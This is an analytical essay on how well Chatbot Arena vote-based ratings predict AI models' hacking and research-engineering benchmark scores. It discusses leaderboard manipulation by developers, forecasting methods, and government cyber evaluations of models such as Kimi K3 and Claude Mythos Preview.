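A pooled ranking could also hide large differences between voters. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times, using data on 20 models. The users' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 under Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts ratings after each result, and only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model. They concluded that the overall ranking is a poor guide to what most individual users prefer.

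However, many of these users had cast too few votes to produce a reliable ranking. Each vote involves two models, so someone with 25 votes has judged each of the 20 models only two or three times on average. A model that wins all of its few comparisons has no finite Bradley–Terry rating, because a higher rating always fits its results better. A couple of lucky wins can therefore put a model at the top. Elo starts all models at the same rating and moves them by at most 32 points per vote, so luck has less effect. Both calculations used the same votes, so the difference between 0.04 and 0.43 must come from the methods, not the users' tastes.

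Chance might explain much of the remaining disagreement too. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The win rates from a user with average tastes would then correlate with the true ones at about 0.4 after 25 votes and about 0.6 after 59, the average number of prompts per user in the study. Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether their correlations differed from zero. It would have been more informative to compare them with the correlations from simulated users who all had the same tastes.

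Some of the differences in taste may still be real. The researchers predicted users' Elo ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts, with 35% less error than if they had used the average ratings for everyone. But they tested these predictions on only 18 users and chose the prediction model's settings by how well it did on those same users.

### Models selected to win votes

Developers can adapt a model to voters' tastes before they submit it. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and an "experimental" version reached second place on Arena, while the standard version ranked 32nd. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had labelled the experimental version as optimised for conversation, and Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. LMArena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version. In these, it consistently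 wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported.

In a statement quoted in full by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was changing its policies to prevent similar confusion.

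Style control had lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth place. If the two versions were equally capable, voters were mostly responding to qualities that style control did not measure. The experimental version may also have given better answers. A fall of thirty places can exaggerate the difference, since The Decoder notes that the scores were often very close. Still, the two versions probably differed much less in their ability to write exploits than in rank.

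Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before the release. Many of these researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. They argued that a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. The highest of 27 measurements is typically about two standard errors above their average. If each score has a margin of error of about ±20 points, which is two standard errors, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would appear about 20 points better than it is.

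To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names. It scored 1,052 the first time and 1,069 the second, and four other models scored in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. This is true, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

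*The Leaderboard Illusion* and LMArena disagree about how much a developer gains by testing many variants of a model. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address developers' freedom to hide their other scores.

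New votes correct for luck, but they do not remove a real advantage in pleasing voters. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different variants of a larger model, one scored 1,059 and the other 1,097. LMArena approves of developers using the site to find their best models, which is reasonable if the aim is to build a chatbot that people like. But if several variants are equally good at exploits, releasing the most popular one raises the developer's rating without changing that skill.

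Training on data from Arena could have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. An AI judge compared their answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The three versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of these comparisons, while their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena objected that no people had voted in this experiment, so the effect on actual Arena ratings could be smaller or larger. The result is still a reason not to treat a higher preference score as evidence of greater knowledge.

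When models have close scores, very few votes can decide their order. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that changing a handful of selected votes out of 57,477 was enough to replace the top model. Random changes barely affected the overall order, and it took far more selected changes to put one model ahead of another by more than the margins of error. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that deliberate manipulation could substantially raise the rank of nearly every model tested.

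## How well ratings predict cyber and research-engineering scores across models

Private testing, formatting and luck can move a model's Arena rating by tens of points, which is enough to reorder the top of the list. Models differ by much more over longer periods. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model on Arena gained about 220 points between May 2023 and August 2024. The best case for votes rests on these large differences. If models that write better emails and fix more scripts are usually also better at hacking, voters who see only the emails and scripts will still rank models roughly correctly on hacking, even if they couldn't recognise a working exploit.

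### One factor behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers measure this with principal component analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted average of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If it accounts for most of the variation, it can serve as a general capability factor.

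*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to 77 open models. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming.

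Ruan and colleagues also used simple benchmarks to predict how well models would work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. They closely predicted GPT-4's performance from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability mattered most, which is encouraging for forecasts of hacking and research engineering because both consist largely of writing and running code. About a quarter of Arena's prompts involve coding, so votes should reflect some of this ability.

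Newer benchmarks show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared 15 of them and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. So a model's rank on a mathematics benchmark predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models tend to have higher correlations. For example, the models with METR time horizons range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

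Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. Among 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. When Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below it, the first component still accounted for 77%. Models that scored above the line on one benchmark therefore tended to do so on the others, a pattern that would be necessary for votes to rank models of the same age.

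Krakauer's results for single periods are less reassuring. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.43 among four models released from September 2024 onwards, after the first reasoning models had appeared. These samples are too small to establish that the correlation declined.

### Why abilities rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses a broader set of benchmarks, all created since 2023, and the first component is also smaller there, accounting for about half of the variation. Models that score high on the second component, which is only just distinguishable from noise, are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

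Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers do separate work on each skill, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics.

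If one ability drives performance on all these skills, a developer can hardly build a much better chatbot without also making it better at hacking, so everyday votes would indirectly reflect hacking ability. If each skill takes separate work, a developer could invest heavily in hacking or neglect it, and votes would show little sign of either choice.

### A capability scale without votes

The Epoch Capabilities Index expresses general capability as one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

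score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

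Capability on this scale predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, meaning that it accounted for 85% of the variation. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75 on its own, and the median for single benchmarks was 0.62. Desai and colleagues had found a general factor only in tasks that take one exchange. This result suggests that general capability also helps predict performance on long tasks with tools, which matters for premise 3, the claim that what voters perceive goes together with skills they can't perceive.

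Epoch AI's index excludes Arena ratings and benchmarks that use similar ratings because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. Agreement between votes and the index, such as the rank correlation of 0.72 on the French voting site, is therefore not circular.

### Forecasting hacking scores from votes

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used Arena ratings to forecast scores on tests of hacking, software engineering and AI research engineering. Their method has two steps:

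rating = a + b × release date

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(rating − m)))

The first step extends a straight line of ratings over time to estimate the best model's rating on a future date. The second uses a sigmoid to convert that rating into a benchmark score. A model with rating m scores 50%, and k determines how steep the curve is. Suppose 50 more rating points raise a model's score from 50% to 62%. On the same curve, the same gain would raise a model that scores 90% to only about 94%.

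Pimpale and colleagues chose this method after comparing six methods on data from 38 models and six benchmarks. They backtested each one by using it to predict scores that were already known. Predictions from Arena ratings had a typical error of 0.080 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first principal component did slightly better, with an error of 0.068. The error was 0.102 for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and 0.146 for release date.

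Ratings therefore contained information that release dates did not. Votes probably helped to distinguish developers' largest models from the small, cheap ones released alongside them. The ratings also agreed well with the first component, with an R² of 0.74 (a correlation of 0.86). They are easier to obtain than training compute figures, since ratings are public for most leading models and developers often keep compute secret.

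The researchers backtested the method on six question-and-answer benchmarks, then used it to forecast scores for agents that run commands, edit files and work through long tasks. Good backtest results do not establish that the method works for such agents.

The final forecasts also depend only indirectly on votes. Substituting the first equation into the second leaves a formula whose only input is the release date. Ratings help determine the shape of the curve, but every model released on the same day gets the same forecast. Accurate forecasts would therefore support a trend over time, but they wouldn't show that votes can correctly rank two models of the same age.

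### The forecasts for January 2026

The forecasts, published in February 2025, covered three benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions, SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and RE-Bench has the seven research-engineering problems described earlier. The low-elicitation forecasts assumed a basic agent set-up. The high-elicitation forecasts used the best publicly reported scores, but there were none for RE-Bench.

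Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the best scores at the end of 2025 with the median predictions from a survey of 421 participants, most of whom had some experience in AI.

| Benchmark | Forecast, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
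| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, the high-elicitation forecasts were close to the survey medians and missed in the same directions, so a simple formula based on public ratings did about as well as the typical participant. The survey did much better on RE-Bench, but its participants were forecasting the best score rather than the score with little elicitation.

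The Cybench forecast was 16 percentage points too low, and the forecast date for reaching 90% was too late. Pimpale and colleagues expected a high-elicitation agent to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. *Cybench*, a web page that reproduces Anthropic's results, lists scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was out by February 2026, before the interval began.

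These figures come from only 35 of the 40 tasks, so they are not strictly comparable. The page also lists a perfect single-attempt score for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that score for up to 30 attempts per task. Both sources report that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, scored 100% on the first attempt. Even if it had failed all five missing tasks, it would have scored 87.5% on the full set.

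The Cybench forecast probably missed partly because few people had tried to get high scores beforehand, so even the "high elicitation" forecast reflected only modest elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues suggested this explanation after noticing that their low and high forecasts were much closer together for Cybench than for SWE-bench. The low forecast may have been more accurate, since TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 55%. That comparison is fair only if the testers used a similarly basic set-up.

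The other likely reason is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Almost all the models used to make the forecasts had improved mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method did not account for the new approach, and some of them thought the forecasts were too conservative. Reasoning could greatly improve a model's hacking while barely changing its answers in everyday chat, in which case its Cybench score would be higher than its rating implied.

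Early results fit this explanation. On Princeton University's *Cybench Leaderboard*, the small reasoning model o3-mini solved 10 of the 40 tasks for $5.88. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without this training, solved seven for $265.89. Each model was run only once, so the three-task difference could easily be luck, but the smaller model was at least competitive.

On RE-Bench, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, but on only five of the seven problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Pro's score as 1.04. Both figures are well above the forecast of 0.73. The forecast relied on METR's tests, which involved little elicitation, and Google had good reason to put more effort into testing its own model. Better elicitation and better models may therefore both explain why the scores exceeded the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1.0 around December 2026, about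 a year after it happened. Their 95% interval included the actual date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so this is weak evidence that their method is accurate.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the high forecast was about six points above the actual score. Other forecasters also predicted too high a score. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the project had predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. The sigmoid approaches 100%, but between 5% and 10% of the problems probably contain errors, which may explain some of the overshoot. Epoch AI doubts that these errors explain all of it, because models in its tests have collectively solved 87% of the problems.

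The low SWE-bench forecast of 54% is harder to check because developers rarely publish results from a deliberately basic set-up. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% with a single attempt at each problem, so the forecast was probably too low.

Either of the two steps could have caused these misses. The best rating may have risen faster than the straight line predicted, or models may have scored higher than earlier models would have at the same rating. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports an Arena rating of 1,501 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Entering that rating into the fitted curves would help separate the two errors, as long as Arena's scale had not shifted in the meantime.

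The forecasts correctly predicted that all three scores would rise substantially within a year, which is useful evidence for a trend. But their timing on Cybench was off by most of a year, a serious error for someone planning defences against AI-assisted attacks.

### Why the link weakens among leading models

A correlation that is strong across all models can be weak among models with similar ratings, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points across all models, scores on a hacking test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the correlation between them is 0.86. A model rated 100 points higher then scores about 17 percentage points higher on average, but individual models' scores vary around this trend with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

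Now consider only leading models, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The differences in rating account for a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points in hacking scores, but the scatter around the average relationship is still about 10. The correlation among these models is

4.3 / √(4.3² + 10.2²) ≈ 0.39

The arcsine formula used earlier for hospitals implies that ratings would correctly order 83% of random pairs drawn from all models, but only 63% of pairs drawn from the leading ones. The chance of ordering a particular pair correctly depends on how far apart the two models' ratings are.

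| Lead in rating points | Expected lead on the hacking test | Chance that the higher-rated model scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 percentage points | 55% |
| 34 | 5.8 percentage points | 66% |
| 100 | 17 percentage points | 88% |
| 200 | 34 percentage points | 99% |

The second row matches the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. Even with a strong overall correlation, the top model would have only about a two-in-three chance of being better at hacking than the fifteenth.

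The example probably overstates how well votes predict hacking scores. The 0.86 correlation is between ratings and the general factor, which hacking may follow less closely. Epoch AI's index has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, but the range is from 0.46 to 0.96. If votes reflect hacking only through general ability, the correlation between ratings and hacking scores would be about 0.77 (0.86 × 0.90). Among models with a quarter of the spread, it would fall to about 0.29. But leading developers may use such similar methods that their models scatter less, in which case the correlation would fall less.

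Leading models tend to score close together. Ho and colleagues found the top ten within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so that gap represents about four months of progress. But the field moves quickly. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* shows that the model ranked first on the index when it came out in November 2025 and has since fallen to 55th out of 240.

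Models also score close together on current security tasks, such as those in Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests models on finding and patching security bugs. In early November, less than six percentage points separated the top nine models. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 75.5%, and its larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.6%. A general ranking that put the larger model first would have ordered this pair incorrectly, though a difference of less than one point may be due to chance.

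Some of the scatter also comes from specialisation, which more votes or larger benchmarks would not remove. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. A developer that specialises in coding agents may therefore produce models that are consistently better at exploits than their ratings predict.

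Ratings based on votes predict the order of models' cyber and research-engineering scores reasonably well when the ratings are at least a hundred points apart, as they usually are for a current model and one from two years ago. They poorly predict which of the current leading models is best at hacking.

### Predicted scores and danger

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would not establish how dangerous a model is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set of cyber tests, but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Using the model's rating to predict its score correctly would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about its danger, depending on which set was chosen. Google concluded that the model had reached the company's alert threshold for cyber risk, but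 not the more serious level that the alert is meant to warn of.

RE-Bench has a similar problem. A score of 1.0 matches the expert reference solution, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 in its Deep Think mode, but it was still below Google's alert threshold for the risk of AI systems doing AI research. Google had earlier reported that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially below that threshold. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

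A general capability score doesn't provide the missing threshold either. Epoch AI scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, but it could have chosen other numbers. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where even the gaps between scores depend on modelling assumptions.

If evaluators base a warning threshold on the ratings of earlier models that passed hacking tests, the warning could come too late when one skill suddenly improves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Much of the gain came from tests of exploit development. Such a threshold would have caught this jump only if non-expert voters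 had also rated the new model unusually highly.

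## Models that voters rate alike and expert tests separate

Ratings can lag behind a sudden gain in one skill. They can also hide large differences between models on sale at the same time, and in 2026 this affected how people compared American and Chinese AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, concluded that the performance gap between the two countries' models had "effectively closed". It based this conclusion on two Arena ratings from March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the American models with 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview led the Chinese ones with 1,464. The survey described this as a 2.7% lead for the American model.

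That percentage is meaningless because it divides the 39-point lead by 1,464, and Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the same lead would be 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the lead would be 8.4%. In either case, Opus 4.6 would still win 55.6% of votes between the two models.

Percentages also distort comparisons over time. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) by 174 points, which Stanford HAI reported as 15.2%. The same lead would be only 13.1% for a model rated 1,503, although voters would prefer the stronger model 73% of the time in both cases. The Next Web (2026) reported the 2.7% as a lead of "less than three percentage points" in model performance, but the two models' shares of the vote differ by about eleven percentage points.

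A 39-point lead is still small, which is good evidence for the survey's claim that people who chat with the two models like them almost equally. At about the same time, the US government was testing whether the models are equally capable, which is a separate question.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, subject by subject

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, uses task benchmarks to compare American and Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested V4 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. The gap varied greatly by subject.

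| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
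| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro did about as well in mathematics and science as Opus 4.6, the top model on Arena when Stanford took its ratings. It did far worse on the last three benchmarks. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI keeps the tasks private. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of them and estimated the 32% score from the results.

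Some of the contrast is because the mathematics tests have become too easy. SMT has only 58 problems, so the difference between 99% and 96% is fewer than two problems, and a model that solves all of them can't extend its lead. But FrontierScience left plenty of room for improvement, and GPT-5.5 led by only five percentage points there, so V4 Pro really was closer to the best American model in science than in hacking.

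CAISI also combines its results into a single number for each model, which it calls an Elo score. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. That 460-point lead means GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The 460 points aren't directly comparable to the 39 on Arena, because CAISI's scale reflects the odds of solving a task and Arena's reflects the odds of winning a vote. If two models both solve the tasks that voters set, votes may split evenly between them even if one would do much better on harder tasks.

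CAISI had found a similar pattern in December 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 89.3% on a test of academic knowledge, compared with 89.8% for GPT-5, and slightly beat GPT-5 on SMT. But on the hacking benchmark Cybench, it scored 40.0%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI also published scores for several other models from 2025 that Arena still ranks, so the order voters put them in can be compared with their scores on different skills. The ranks below come from Arena on 22 November 2026 and use only votes on prompts about software and IT, which is probably the closest of Arena's occupational fields to hacking.

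| Model | Rank by votes | GPQA | SWE-bench Verified | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 111 | 83.8% | 56.2% | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 140 | 81.3% | 44.6% | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5 | 144 | 86.9% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 159 | 79.3% | 54.8% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 179 | 72.6% | 25.4% | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 230 | 71.2% | 42.6% | 42.2% | 49.5% |

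Votes on software prompts predicted the six models' science scores better than their hacking scores. The model voters ranked higher also scored higher on GPQA, a science test, in 13 of the 15 possible pairs, and on SWE-bench in 11. It scored higher in only nine pairs on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web software, and in seven on Cybench, where one other pair tied.

Most of this difference comes from one model. Voters rank gpt-oss last of the six, but it scored higher on Cybench than all the Chinese models in the table. Without gpt-oss, the voters' ranking is correct for eight of the remaining ten pairs on GPQA, seven each on SWE-bench and CVE-Bench, and six on Cybench, so the four benchmarks differ little. Someone who infers hacking skill from votes can therefore misjudge a specialised model, but six models are too few to establish how often this happens.

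### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the same day it reached first place on Arena's board for frontend coding, where people compare web pages and apps built by models. According to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*, K3 had 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618. K3's predecessor had ranked 18th. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, took the ranking as a hint that the gap between China and the United States could be closing faster than expected. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model did real work.

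K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 corresponds to winning 57% of votes between the two. K3's rating was still preliminary, and part of the lead may reflect a change in which votes Arena counted. On 19 June, Arena (2026) had listed Fable 5 at 1,654 on this board. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company updated Fable 5's coding score on 12 July to include only votes from 1 July onwards. K3's score of 1,679 is 25 points above Fable 5's older score.

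K3 also did well on Arena's agent leaderboard, which scores working sessions on signals such as completed tasks and complaints. 0dev's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (Max) Tops Open-Weight Models in Agent Arena* reported that K3 ranked first among all models for confirmed success and fourth for the balance of praise and complaints.

A week after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The main benchmark was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which covers 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The scoring program checks for 16 achievements of increasing severity. At the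 low end, the model makes V8 crash. Further up, it reads and writes memory that should be out of reach, then takes control of the order in which V8 carries out instructions. At the top, it runs code of its own choosing, which could let an attacker hijack the target.

K3 earned 32% of the available achievements but did not reach code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20. Bad luck is unlikely to explain K3's failures, since a model with even a 10% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 only about 1% of the time.

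The two institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but the institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them.

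The institutes called these results preliminary. K3's estimated overall cyber capability is based on ExploitBench alone, so it may be better or worse at other kinds of hacking than estimated. The institutes also did not name the "most cyber-capable" models, so the models that reached code execution on 20 flaws may not be Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which voters compared with K3.

K3 looks much closer to some other American models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. K3's 32% is about six percentage points below Opus 4.8's score. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2 itself scored 21.4% in the earlier report and 24% in the later one. Still, "0 against 20" compares K3 with the models that are best at hacking, and quoting it as the gap between Chinese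 and American models in general would exaggerate that gap.

The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests before or after the model handles them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore compared what the models could do. With those filters on, a stronger American model might have given a member of the public who asked for an exploit less help than K3 would.

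The votes and tests of K3 can both be accurate, since almost anyone can judge a web page by using it. K3 also did well on measures other than Arena's, leading all models on a test of automated office workflows and coming third on a comparison of professional work in fields such as finance and law, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It was a mistake to treat first place in web design as evidence about AI capability as a whole.

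### Two Claude models one point apart

Differences between countries could have many causes, such as what each country's developers choose to work on. Comparing two models from the same developer rules out some of them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. In September, Arena listed Fable 5 at 1,506 on its text board and Opus 4.6 at 1,505, so voters would choose the newer model 50.1% of the time. In November, the two were one point apart on software prompts, at 1,538 and 1,537.

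Fable 5 scores higher than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, at 161.0 to 155.6, although the margins of error overlap. Voters also apparently preferred Fable 5 when they asked for a working web page, but rated the two models alike in chat. Arena's frontend page for 19 June lists the best model at each price. Opus 4.6 cost less than Fable 5 but more than GLM-5.2 and is not on the list, so its rating was probably below GLM-5.2's 1,593, and therefore at least 61 points below Fable 5's.

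The comparison on hacking has to be indirect because the closest published scores are for models related to Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra guardrails for public use. Epoch AI noted that Mythos 5 did modestly better on cyber benchmarks than Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's scores are therefore a reasonable guide to what the model underneath Fable 5 can do. The scores on The Last Ones come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the rest come from CAISI's two reports.

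| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (software) | 60% | 80.1% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 65.6% |
| The Last Ones (hacking), average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The two models score almost the same on science questions but differ by about 20 percentage points on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. If the model underneath Fable 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview, two models with very different abilities in hacking and engineering have nearly identical Arena ratings.

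However, Arena's voters never used that model without its guardrails. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, presumably to answer requests that the guardrails stopped. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) wrote of it in *Agents on Rails*, a test of AI models on web-programming tasks, that "it does security work now", which suggests that Fable 5 had refused such work. A person who asked Fable 5 for an exploit may therefore have seen a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. For an ordinary customer with a security question, Fable 5 may have been no better than Opus 4.6, but someone who obtained the underlying model without its guardrails would have had a much more capable hacking tool.

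### Prompts, long tasks, refusals and withheld models

The simplest reason for these differences is that voters ask for things other than what the expert tests measure. By November 2026, about a third of the votes on Arena's text board were on prompts about software and IT, but that category ranges from spreadsheet formulas to phone apps. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of prompts in another collection of chats concerned security or privacy.

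Counting only votes on software prompts does not separate the leading models. The top fifteen were within 22 points of each other on these prompts in November. Most everyday programming questions are probably easy for all of them, so a voter often sees two correct answers and decides by taste. Harder prompts would help separate the models, even if none involved hacking. Arena has moved slightly toward harder prompts since May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. The changelog describes the prompts in these chats as longer, harder and more often about coding.

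Task length also matters. AISI lets a model use up to 100 million tokens on one attempt at The Last Ones, whereas conversations on Arena are usually very short. A full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* That is roughly 1,200 times the median cost of a software prompt with the same model, which Arena puts at $0.07.

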